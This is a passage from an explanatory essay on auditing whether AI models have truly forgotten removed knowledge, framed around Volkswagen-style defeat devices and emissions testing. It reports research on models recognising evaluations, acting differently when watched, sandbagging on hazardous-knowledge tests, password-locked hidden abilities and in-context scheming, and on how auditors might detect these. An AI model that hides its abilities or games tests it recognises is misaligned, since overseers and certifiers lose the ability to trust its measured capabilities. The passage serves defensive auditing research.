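JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

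Here *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Unlike −log *p*, the resulting distance can never exceed log 2, so training cannot keep improving the score by ruining the model. The adjustments are also small at first, while "No idea" is still an improbable answer. This allows longer training without much damage.

The researchers tested it on 100 questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. Under strict scoring, with 15 paraphrases of each question, Llama 3.2 3B answered 76% correctly before removal and 0% afterwards. Its accuracy on related events fell only from 60% to 56%. The test paraphrases came from different language models than the training paraphrases. Varied wording in training was apparently not needed, since longer training on the original wordings alone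 also reduced accuracy to 0%.

Famous people were harder to remove. After ten were removed from Phi-3 Mini, 6% of the short-answer questions and 16% of the blanks still drew out the fact in at least one version. With 20 removed, the short-answer figure rose to 17%. The model's accuracy on related people fell from 61% to 42%, which suggests that some of the forgetting again came from wider damage. JensUn is the best-supported of these methods, but its tests stayed close to ordinary English questions and didn't include translations or descriptions that left out the name. Its "No idea" replies also differ from what a model without the facts would often say.

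Lizzo and Heck found a hint that removal can extend across languages. They identified one component of the weights that the languages shared and smaller components specific to each. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing a language-specific one mainly affected that language. It is unknown whether quizzes, conversations and descriptions have a similar shared component.

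### Whether to call it a defeat device

Format-dependent forgetting fits Ferrara's three conditions fairly well. The discriminator is the form of the question, the swap is an undeclared change from ignorance to knowledge, and the gap can be large. If a certificate had been based on the first set of questions about scientific claims, OLMo would have scored 58% in the test and 88% outside it. The original model scored 5 points lower on the second set than on the first, so the excess gap is 35 points when the original model is used in place of an ignorant reference.

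The case against calling this a defeat device is that it is a failure to generalise, which is very common in machine learning. Even the unaltered Qwen3 8B scored 12 points lower on well-known technology figures when the questions left out their names, and nobody would call that a defeat device. The model also does not need to represent that it is being tested, though neither did Volkswagen's software.

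A further objection is that the forgetting follows the form of the training, which may not match the form of the test. With the same weights, the refusal-trained Llama would have had a defeat device under a short-answer certificate but not under a multiple-choice one, because it did worse in use than in the multiple-choice test. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, copied their curves from the official test procedures.

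Selection by test score largely answers this last objection, which is the strongest. When a developer trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the lowest quiz score, the forgetting matches the quiz because of that selection, whether or not anyone intended it. The label therefore fits well where the provider used the certificate's question form in training or selection, and poorly where the provider had never seen that form. A court that looked for an objective purpose, as the English High Court did for engines, might reject the label in both cases, while a court that looked only at effects, as American emissions law does, might accept it in both.

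If the certificate says that the knowledge is gone, it is unsound whether this is a defeat device or a failure to generalise. Those who see a defeat device would withdraw the certificate and ask why the provider did not disclose the trigger. Those who see a failure to generalise could let the provider try again. They could also narrow the claim to what the test supports, for instance that the model scores no better than guessing on four-option questions in English, but that claim would be of little use to Anna Berg.

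In both cases the auditor needs to know which forms of question the provider used to train the model and to choose the version, so that she can use other forms. Changing only the type of answer is not enough, as the results for questions without names show. In every form she uses, she also has to ask about knowledge the model should have kept. Otherwise the removal will look successful even if the model refuses all short questions or has deteriorated as badly as Llama did. All these experiments concern people, events and scientific claims, mostly in models with 3 to 8 billion weights. How far the forgetting of hazardous knowledge depends on form in the largest models remains to be measured.

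Asking questions in new forms can reveal knowledge the model still has, because the model reacts only to the form of the question and not to anything else about the auditor. This advantage is temporary if the auditor publishes the new forms. The next provider can add conversational questions to the forget set and to the score used to choose between versions. Selection will then favour whichever model does badly on both the original test form and the conversational one but well on a third.

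## Whether models recognise tests and withhold what they know

New forms of question would not expose a model that works out from other clues that an auditor is asking, and then keeps its knowledge to itself. No engineer would have had to install anything, and the provider might never have seen the auditor's questions. Ferrara would call such a device strongly emergent. It requires four things to be true at once:

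1. The model still has the knowledge, in a form it can use when it answers.
2. The model can tell the certification test from ordinary use.
3. The model is disposed to withhold the knowledge in the test.
4. Nobody gave the model that disposition, by training or by instruction.

If a model has no usable knowledge, its low score is accurate. If somebody gave the model a disposition to withhold what it knows, the case belongs with the devices that providers build or that removal training leaves behind. The experiments on format-dependent forgetting show that altered models often keep usable knowledge, at least about people and scientific claims. Researchers have often measured whether models recognise tests, but they have hardly looked for withholding in unlearned models.

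### Asking models whether they are in a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by showing the model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. They report the result, as Nayan and colleagues do, as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random test transcript higher than a random ordinary one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Suppose a model scores three test transcripts at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two ordinary ones at 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

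Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models recognise tests in 2025, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Nine leading models judged whether 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models using software tools to carry out a task. Needham's team asked every model the same five questions, chosen for how well and how cheaply they worked with GPT-4.1.

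EvalDetectBench repeats the exercise with newer models and a more careful choice of questions. It has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, such as public chats and coding sessions shared by developers. Li and colleagues wrote or collected 20 questions. Most ask directly whether the conversation is an evaluation, but three are indirect, such as whether the phrasing seems spontaneous. For each model, they searched for the combination of up to five questions that worked best on a fifth of the transcripts. A transcript's score is the share of the chosen questions to which the model answers "test".

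The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models scored higher in each of the three commercial families. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.80 and then 0.83, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87, and Anthropic's from 0.76 to 0.88 and then 0.89. Size may explain Anthropic's rise as well as age does, since its lowest-scoring model, Haiku, is small and came out only four months before the other two. The four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The newest models in the study date from March 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

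Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one otherwise. They also have to assume that the models answer honestly.

The benchmark includes items from the biology part of WMDP. Three leading models judged whether these items were tests. Each was asked in four or five different ways, for a total of 13 combinations of model and question. In 11 of these, the model called every WMDP item a test, and in the other two it did so at least three quarters of the time. But the sample was only ten items, and a model that recognised three quarters of such items would still get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰).

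False alarms were common too. In a separate comparison, six models judged ordinary coding sessions and gave an average score of about 0.5, so they answered "test" about half the time. Li and colleagues did not compare WMDP items with ordinary questions about viruses, which is the comparison that matters for a removal test. Their results make it very likely that leading models can recognise a WMDP item as a test, but it is unknown how often the same models would mistake a student's or a patient's question for one. That uncertainty matters less than it seems to because, as Volkswagen's engineers understood, a defeat device can work despite false alarms as long as it rarely misses a test.

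### Looking for recognition inside the model

A question about tests may itself put the idea of a test into the model's answer. Some researchers therefore use linear probes, which read the model's internal signals instead. Let *a*(*x*) be the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a prompt *x*. The researcher averages these lists over known test prompts and over known ordinary prompts, and takes the difference:

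*w* = mean of *a* over test prompts − mean of *a* over ordinary prompts

The probe's score for a new prompt is *w* · *a*(*x*), the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two vectors. A high score means the prompt affects this layer more like a test than like an ordinary request.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, tried several probes on Llama 3.3 70B, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.83. The simple probe they preferred scored 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prompt length alone and 0.60 for the number of special characters alone. The probe therefore detected more than those two features, but it may still have relied only on format.

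Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they announced a real user or an evaluator, then used it to separate questions in an honesty benchmark from real users' chats. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. This somewhat overstates the probes' performance, because the researchers chose the best layer from the same results. At several layers of the Olmo models, the probe did worse than chance. The benchmark and the chats also differed in topic, style and length. Devbunova's finding that probes can respond to a rigid template is still a concern, though a smaller one because the paired prompts had the same style.

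Olmo's developers publish the model at several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could check when the distinction appears. It was already present in the base model, before any training for conversation, and later training sharpened it. A model can evidently learn to recognise tests without anyone deliberately teaching it to.

### Voiced and unvoiced awareness

Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated that someone had inserted an odd sentence into a retrieval task "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Models that write out their reasoning before answering make such remarks more often, and developers count them because they are easy to find. According to Li and colleagues, the rate of such remarks in Anthropic's tests rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

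The absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues had another model check 3,000 responses from each of their six models to questions from the honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of test awareness, although the probes could distinguish these questions from ordinary chats. The probe's score for a question correlated only weakly (always below 0.19) with whether the model mentioned a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that most open models almost never voiced awareness of being tested in scenarios that gave them an opportunity to misbehave.

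A falling rate is just as hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Opus 4.6 was better at identifying tests when asked about a finished conversation, but it mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11% for Opus 4.5. The drop alone would suggest that the problem was going away.

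A model can also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it never says so. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They regenerated parts of the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0%, and a smaller one by 65.3%. An auditor who searched the models' reasoning for suspicious remarks would have missed both differences. However, researchers had trained these models to behave differently in tests.

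### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without deliberately failing it, and recognition does harm only if it changes the model's answers. Nearly all the research on this concerns safety tests, which check whether a model refuses dangerous requests or misbehaves when it has the chance.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic result in *Evaluation Faking*. They gave 17 models harmful requests and made each model's reasoning begin with a statement that this was an evaluation. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average, and for the reasoning model QwQ-32B it rose from 9% to 98%. One of the study's two sets of requests used a role-play meant to get round refusals, so part of the rise may have come from interrupting the role-play, which any sentence might have done.

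Four other studies, all summarised by Donnelly and colleagues, differ as much in their designs as in their results. Three state their conclusions in their titles: *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026), *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) and *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (Deckenbach and colleagues, 2026). Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined the question as part of a larger study of training against scheming.

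| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Knecht and colleagues | Inserted or removed voiced awareness in the reasoning of open models | At most small effects on the answers |
| Schoen and colleagues | Inserted or removed voiced awareness in the reasoning | The rate of covert actions changed |
| Aranguri and Bloom | Compared voiced awareness with behaviour across models | Voiced awareness often went with safer behaviour |
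| Deckenbach and colleagues | Trained models on knowledge about how evaluations work | Safer behaviour, even with no voiced awareness |

Aranguri and Bloom's result is a correlation, and a blatantly harmful request could easily cause both the remark and the refusal. Knecht's and Schoen's teams made similar changes but measured different things. A passing thought about being watched may affect whether a model takes a hidden action during a long task without affecting how it answers a plain question. Deckenbach's team changed what the models knew before the test began, which would explain why the effect occurred without the models remarking on the test. However, training on such material could also make a model more cautious in general.

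*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) may help reconcile some of this. The researchers found the 5,000 neurons (single values inside the network) whose activity differed most when a model voiced awareness of being tested, and held them at their usual level for the rest of its reasoning. Voiced awareness fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. In QwQ-32B, refusals also fell, even in responses that had never mentioned a test. The loss of voiced awareness accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from a part of the neurons' output that drives refusal directly.

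If awareness and refusal share some of the same mechanisms, they will tend to rise and fall together, as Aranguri and Bloom observed, and deleting the words that express awareness will make little difference, as Knecht's team found. Fan's result for the same model, QwQ-32B, is harder to explain this way, though a sentence that researchers force into the start of the reasoning may have more influence than the remarks a model makes unprompted. The overlap would also complicate studies that steer models away from awareness, such as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* and the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, because the steering may weaken refusal directly.

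The effect may be small in commercial models. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness and a tendency to reason about grading, with "only modest behavioral effects".

### From safety tests to knowledge tests

Fan and colleagues deliberately left out tests of ability, and their safety results may not carry over to them. A model that recognises a safety test and produces what the examiner seems to want will refuse, but in a quiz the same tendency would lead it to answer correctly, because developers train models to do well on such questions. It would then reveal whatever knowledge the removal had left. To withhold that knowledge, the model would have to recognise that it was being tested and also infer that this test, unlike almost every other quiz, rewards wrong answers.

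Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between kinds of test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the reasoning of Qwen3 32B by whether it treated a request as a test of the model's abilities or of its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it took the request for a test of ability. The prompts came from a safety benchmark and were not quiz questions, but the result suggests that believing its abilities are being tested makes a model more likely to answer.

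Refusal is the most plausible link between the two kinds of test. If a model refuses more often when it recognises a test, and the auditor marks refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on hazardous knowledge will fall without any plan to conceal that knowledge. This probably matters little on WMDP, since Llama 3.3 70B refused only 1% to 2% of the questions in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. An auditor who compares the probabilities of the four answer letters never sees a refusal. Otherwise, she can count refusals separately from wrong answers, which takes no extra effort.

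### A model that marks what it takes for a test

Researchers cannot check whether a probe has detected unvoiced awareness in a particular conversation, because the only way to find out what the model recognised is to ask it, and asking changes the conversation. In November 2026, Donnelly and colleagues published a model that avoids this problem. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put the sign § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but left the sign in its answers. The researchers could then see whether the model had treated each prompt as a test, even when its reasoning did not mention one.

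The table shows how often the sign appeared when a system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) told the model that it belonged to this family. In the middle column, the prompt also said that the conversation was an evaluation, and in the last column, that it was not.

| Prompts | No further statement | "This is an evaluation" | "This is not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general-knowledge quiz) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
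| TruthfulQA (questions about common falsehoods) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6% | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| WildChat (real users' chats) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

The new model marked almost every item in the general-knowledge quiz but few of the harmful requests, although both come from benchmarks. The original Qwen model showed a similar split. It often remarked that a quiz item looked like a test question, but when it suspected that a harmful request was a test, it was usually because of what the user seemed to want. The new model's marks matched the remarks about test questions and not those about intentions. The term "evaluation awareness" therefore covers two kinds of recognition, and research on behaviour has mostly studied suspicion about the user's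 intentions, which matters less for removal tests.

In the last column, one extra sentence in the system prompt almost eliminated the sign while the quiz items stayed the same, so the sign did not depend on format alone. But the 99.7% figure overstates how reliably an ordinary model would recognise a quiz, because the training examples included capability benchmarks and the researchers kept only the benchmark answers in which the sign had appeared. The original model voiced suspicion about only 34.5% of the MMLU items, although it may have recognised more than it mentioned.

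Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether three families of inspection methods could predict the sign from the model's internal signals. The best method in each family reached a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 over four sets of prompts, and on one of those sets none did clearly better than chance. If a model withheld knowledge because it silently recognised a quiz, current probes might well not detect this.

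### Sandbagging on request

Models can sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability, on hazardous-knowledge tests. In *AI Sandbagging*, which first appeared in 2024, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on dangerous subjects, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and this behaviour carried over to WMDP, which they had kept out of the training. Some models could aim for a particular score, so a model told to underperform could score 26% as easily as zero.

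Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of 1,000 WMDP questions correctly when it tried, and 15.6% when they told it to sandbag. A model that guessed would almost always score between 22% and 28% on that many questions, so the lower score suggests that the model was using its knowledge to avoid the right answers. When they added a suffix to the question that suggested real deployment, the model recovered 83% of the lost score, reaching about 51%. A model told to sandbag can therefore show or withhold its knowledge depending on whether it believes it is being tested.

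These numbers also show how reliable the recognition would have to be. Suppose a certificate requires at most 27%, and the model guesses at random whenever it recognises a test but otherwise scores its usual 58.6%. If it recognises a share *r* of the questions, its score will be

25*r* + 58.6(1 − *r*)

This falls to 27% only if *r* is at least 94%. If the model instead scores 15.6% on the questions it recognises, an *r* of 74% is enough. The level of recognition EvalDetectBench found for WMDP would probably be high enough, but Donnelly's model recognised safety tests much less consistently, and that level would be too low.

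Smaller models sandbag more clumsily. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama 3 8B was told to sandbag and mostly chose options by their position, giving E or F for 58% of its answers. That pattern would have revealed the sandbagging even if the model's score had looked like honest guessing.

### Sandbagging without an instruction

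All of this shows that models can withhold knowledge when told to. There is much less evidence that they do it unprompted. The usual reference is *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models strategically underperformed during spontaneous scheming.

Later experiments usually give models a motive to underperform, even if they do not instruct them to do so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) placed models in a setting where three correct answers would trigger an irreversible process that removes their ability to do arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini worked out that 385 + 898 is 1,283 in the ordinary version of the test, but chose 1,265 in this one. In 99.3% of the cases examined for this model and task, the written reasoning both stated the motive and caused the wrong answer, since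 replacing the reasoning restored the right one. The study found no case in which a model underperformed without its reasoning showing why. On programming tasks, however, some models announced that they would fail and then submitted correct code.

The threat in that experiment is, in effect, knowledge removal. A provider creates the same incentive in practice by running the same quiz before and after each round of removal and continuing until the score is low enough. But an unlearned model normally has no information about this procedure unless the prompt mentions it or its training text describes it.

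Researchers still have to build a dependable example of sandbagging before they can practise finding it, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and similar work.

*Propensities Please* (October 2026) shows how much prompting and training it can take to get a model to withhold what it knows. The system prompt gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, warns that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to modification, and tells it to underperform covertly. Training on invented documents reinforces the message. A note before the question says that the model has already answered ten questions correctly, and that models with more than ten correct answers go through "sabotage-capability removal".

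Anthropic has looked for unprompted sandbagging. According to *Sandbagging*, a page of an online guide to the company's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 transcripts of capability tests for signs such as deliberate inaccuracy. Of these, 403 came from the final model and 597, all on biology, came from a version trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. People then read the 20 most suspicious transcripts and found possible sandbagging in one, according to *Section 4b* of the same guide.

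Finding one case in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 1,000 if the grader catches every case. But the grader may miss some, because a model that silently picks a wrong answer leaves a transcript that looks like an ordinary mistake. Given the work on unvoiced awareness, there is no assurance that the model's reasoning would reveal the choice. Still, withholding would have to affect hundreds of answers per thousand to lower a score from 58% to 27%, and it would be surprising if so few of them looked odd.

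### Unlearned models

Searches of the research literature turned up no report of an unlearned model withholding knowledge of its own accord, but few researchers seem to have looked for this behaviour.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Dingeto adapted a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and watches for a stronger reaction. His version uses a model's internal signals to identify which answer option the model recognises as correct. In a model trained to sandbag, the method found the hidden answer 85% of the time, compared with 30% for questions the model had never been able to answer. Its success rate was also at least 85% in two models that other researchers had built to conceal abilities. In models that had undergone either of two common removal methods, NPO and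 RMU, the rate fell to about the level for questions the model had never been able to answer.

If those unlearned models had been withholding answers the way the sandbagging models did, the method should have detected it. This counts against spontaneous withholding, but on forget-set topics RMU scrambles the internal signals that the method reads, so a low reading could reflect the scrambling. Dingeto does not claim that the knowledge is gone for good, and notes that light further training can bring some of it back. He also warns that a model trained to evade the method could defeat it.

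The scrambling affects whether the model has anything to withhold. Knowledge that returns only after further training is still in the weights in some sense, but the model cannot use it while answering a quiz, so it cannot withhold it either. A model can spontaneously withhold answers only if the removal was shallow enough that it can still produce them.

Removal training might also teach a model to withhold what it knows during tests, without the developer intending it. If a model already represents quiz items as tests, training it to fail quiz questions could tie the failure to that representation. The model would then seem ignorant whenever something suggested a test, including in forms of question the developer never used. The developer would assume that the model had lost the facts or, at worst, had learned to fail questions in the form used in training. Donnelly's model shows that training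 can tie a behaviour to a model's judgement that it is in a test, though this took a large set of documents describing the rule. Nobody appears to have checked whether ordinary removal training does the same. Researchers could give an unlearned model the same quiz with and without a statement that the quiz is not an evaluation, and see whether the statement raises its score by more than it raises a reference model's.

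### How much of the argument holds for knowledge tests

Recognition has the best support of the three premises examined here. When asked, leading models almost always identify WMDP items as tests, and the model that marks tests did the same with a general-knowledge quiz. Some of this evidence comes from small samples, and some from a model whose training helped. But a four-option question is about as obvious as a test can be, and models also recognise tests without being trained to.

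The evidence that models are disposed to withhold what they know is much weaker. On knowledge tests, almost all of it comes from models that someone had instructed, threatened or trained. Evidence that models change their behaviour without such intervention when they recognise a test comes from safety tests. The change there is mostly towards refusal, and studies disagree about its size. On a knowledge test, a tendency to satisfy the examiner would more naturally lead to right answers.

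The remaining requirement is that nobody gave the model the disposition to withhold what it knows. On tests of ability, the only direct evidence for this is the 2024 reports of scheming and one doubtful transcript in a thousand, and none of it involves an unlearned model. If a model fails an auditor's quiz but answers her casual questions, she should therefore suspect the removal training or the provider before she suspects the model of hiding anything. She has less reason to be confident about future models, because each generation tested has been better at recognising tests, and a model that can recognise them needs only a motive to withhold answers.

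## Tests that are hard to recognise

Volkswagen's software could tell a test from an ordinary trip because the official tests were public and always ran the same way. On 25 September 2015, a week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA added tests that carmakers could not look up. In the letter *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), the head of the agency's compliance division told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle in any conditions that normal driving could reasonably involve, to look for defeat devices. He warned them that this would take extra time and put extra miles on the test cars, but he did not describe any of the tests.

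The EPA kept its standard tests but also began to measure exhaust on open roads with portable equipment. It had previously road-tested heavy trucks but not passenger cars, according to Daly and Krisher's *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating* (2015). The Los Angeles Times' *VW cheating scandal prompts EPA to road-test all diesels* (2015) reported that the first round covered 39 diesel models from ten brands and that regulators from California and Canada shared the work.

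According to EPA's *Learn About FCA Violations*, the new screening uncovered the devices in Volkswagen's 3.0-litre engines. The notice about them followed less than six weeks after the letter. The screening also found at least eight undeclared auxiliary devices in about 101,000 Fiat Chrysler diesels, and in January 2019 the governments announced a settlement with a $305 million civil penalty for the company. The vast majority of manufacturers showed that their vehicles complied. The agency says it keeps changing its procedures in ways that manufacturers "can't anticipate".

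The EPA kept only the tests secret. The emission limits and the definition of a defeat device were public, so carmakers could still prepare for an unknown test by building cars whose emission controls kept working in normal driving. An auditor of knowledge removal could likewise publish the subject and the pass mark but not the questions.

### Changing one condition at a time

A bad result on the road shows that something differs from the laboratory, but doesn't identify the difference. *Catching Defeat Devices* (Bernard, German et al., 2019), a study for the ICCT, sets out a seven-step method for finding the cause. Investigators pick a suspicious model, confirm that it passes the official test but pollutes more on the road, and fit it with instruments. They then test it in depth on the road and in the laboratory, analyse the data and, if they work for a regulator, confront the manufacturer.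 In both rounds of in-depth testing, they start from one set of conditions and move gradually towards the other, ideally changing one thing at a time, until emissions jump.

They recommend doing the first road test before the first laboratory test, because a laboratory run might trigger a defeat device that stays active during the later drive and makes the car look clean on the road too.

ICCT's *A Step-by-Step Methodology for Vehicle Testing to Catch Defeat Devices* demonstrates the method on two Mercedes C-Class diesels with similar engines. It reports the results as multiples of the legal limit of 80 mg of NOx per kilometre.

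| Car | Test | Air temperature | NOx, multiple of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C200 | Laboratory, official cycle, cold engine | 23 °C | 0.85 |
| C200 | Laboratory, official cycle, warm engine | 23 °C | 2.6 |
| C200 | Official cycle driven on a track, warm engine | 16 °C | 3.3 |
| C200 | Road, following the EU's road-test rules | 9–15 °C | 4.7 |
| C200 | Road, following the EU's road-test rules | 7–10 °C | 6.4 |
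| C180 | Road, ordinary driving | 2–7 °C | 8.3 |
| C180 | Laboratory, a more realistic urban cycle | 23 °C | 9.9 |
| C180 | Laboratory, the same urban cycle | 12 °C | 16 |
| C180 | Laboratory, the same urban cycle | 0 °C | 20 |

The strongest evidence comes from comparing the first two rows, where only the engine's starting temperature changed. A warm engine should pollute less, because its catalyst is already hot. In American diesels, emissions after a warm restart averaged 15% of those after a cold start, but in the C200 they were three times as high. Each of the higher figures further down is less conclusive on its own, since cold weather and hard driving can raise any diesel's emissions. The 67 recent diesel models that European governments had tested averaged 4.5 times the limit. Bernard and colleagues call the devices "suspected" because they could not compel Mercedes to explain its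 settings.

The researchers also check whether a car's emissions fall again when official test conditions return. If they do, the earlier rise may have an innocent explanation, but the researchers regard emissions that stay high as clear evidence of a defeat device. Emissions stayed high with Volkswagen's software because a car that had left every stored band did not go back into test mode on that trip.

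Evaluators would miss the same pattern in a language model, because they usually start a new conversation for each quiz question. An auditor could ask a model several quiz questions, chat with it casually about viruses, and then return to the quiz in the same conversation. If the model's score rises and stays up, and a reference model's score does not, something in the chat has ended the model's apparent ignorance.

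### Searching near the official test

Road tests are realistic but hard to repeat exactly. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019) instead varied the official test in the laboratory, using a method that turns robust cleanness into a practical test. The tester first records the car's NOx emissions on the official cycle and sets two tolerances, one for how far the speed may depart from the cycle and one for how far the emissions may then change. An algorithm generates new speed profiles within the first tolerance, and the car fails if its emissions on any of them exceed the second. The researchers ran such tests on a real car and needed no access to its software.

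A failure proves that the car broke the rule, but a pass covers only the profiles tested, and the 2019 method gave little help with choosing them. In 2023, Biewer and colleagues added a search that steers towards profiles likely to make the car fail. Such a search measures how much of the permitted margin each test leaves and concentrates on the variations that leave the least.

Small changes to a test can be surprisingly effective. Bernard and colleagues describe how the magazine *Der Spiegel* and the testing company TÜV Nord investigated claims that some Volkswagen group cars could sense whether they were level. When the testers tilted a car slightly by sliding a piece of wood under the wheels that don't turn on the dynamometer, its NOx emissions exceeded the limit by 68%.

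An auditor can search variations of a quiz in the same way. She starts with four-option questions and makes small changes that don't affect the content, such as removing the option letters, dropping the exam instructions or adding a greeting. She keeps the change that most raises the share of correct answers, then varies that version further. A sharp rise after a trivial change is suspicious if a reference model shows no such rise.

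The search is prone to false alarms, though. Suppose the model lacks the knowledge and its expected score is 26% on every version. If the auditor tries 20 versions with 100 questions each, the best score will be about 34% by chance alone. She must repeat that version with new questions before she draws any conclusion. If she doesn't, she makes the same mistake as providers who submit the best of 20 models.

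The search also covers only prompts similar to the quiz questions. A worried patient's message may differ so much from an exam question that no series of small changes would lead to it, so the auditor has to write such messages separately.

### New questions, new forms and unknown accounts

Secret questions are the simplest protection, and they work against a provider that has trained its model on leaked questions. They don't help against a model that fails every four-option question, old or new. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can record everything the auditor asks, so she should use each question for only one certification. If she has the weights and can run the model on her own computers, the questions stay secret and she can reuse them.

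Because a model may react to the form of a question, the auditor asks for each fact in many ways. The experiments on paraphrases and translations show that altered models can fail in one form or language and succeed in another, so the variations should include translations and descriptions that leave out the name. They should also include tasks that use the fact without asking a question, such as correcting a paragraph that gives Anna Berg the wrong street or filling in her delivery label. Each form also needs matching items from the retain set.

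None of this helps if the service recognises the auditor herself. Emissions testers face the same problem with their equipment. Bernard and colleagues point out that a car could detect portable instruments through the diagnostic socket, an open tailgate or changed exhaust pressure, and could use satellite positioning to recognise well-known test routes. An AI service could similarly recognise an auditor from the account name, payment details, network address or several hundred questions about viruses in an afternoon.

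The auditor can make her test hard to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts that the provider can't link to her, and by mixing her questions with unrelated ones. If one message in twenty concerns the removed subject, 375 questions require 7,500 messages. Sending them is tedious but inexpensive, and another language model can write the unrelated ones.

Unknown accounts also help when the provider has submitted one model and sells another, as Meta did with the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick, because the questions go to the model that customers use. They help keep the questions secret too, since a provider who doesn't know which messages come from the auditor can't easily collect them for training. The auditor should use these accounts before she announces the audit, for the same reason that Bernard and colleagues drive the car before they take it to the laboratory.

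### Varying one suspected cue

Ferrara proposes a more systematic version, which he calls Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. The auditor keeps the task the same, varies each of Ferrara's five kinds of trigger in turn, from the layout of the question to signs of monitoring, and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. In the resulting profile, a model without a defeat device should show small changes for all five, while a model with one should show a large change for the trigger it relies on and small changes for the rest.

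The auditor can do this through a public service, without seeing the weights. But the protocol would miss a device that relied on a sixth kind of cue, and the profile shows only which cue matters, not how the model uses it. Ferrara presents the protocol as a proposal for research and reports no trial of it.

It also shares a weakness with any method that removes one cue at a time. Suppose a service withholds its knowledge whenever a question has four lettered options or comes from the auditor's account. These invented scores show what the auditor would find.

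| | Auditor's account | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Four lettered options | 26% | 26% |
| Same options in running text | 26% | 58% |

If she starts from the official test at the top left and changes only the form or only the account, the score stays at 26% and the profile is flat. She finds the device only if she changes both. If she had started from ordinary use at the bottom right, either change alone would have cut the score from 58% to 26%.

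Starting from ordinary use and adding one cue at a time would in turn miss a device that needs both cues at once, because the score would stay at 58%. This is a good reason to copy the ICCT method, in which investigators add road conditions to laboratory tests and laboratory conditions to road tests.

### Borrowing real conversations

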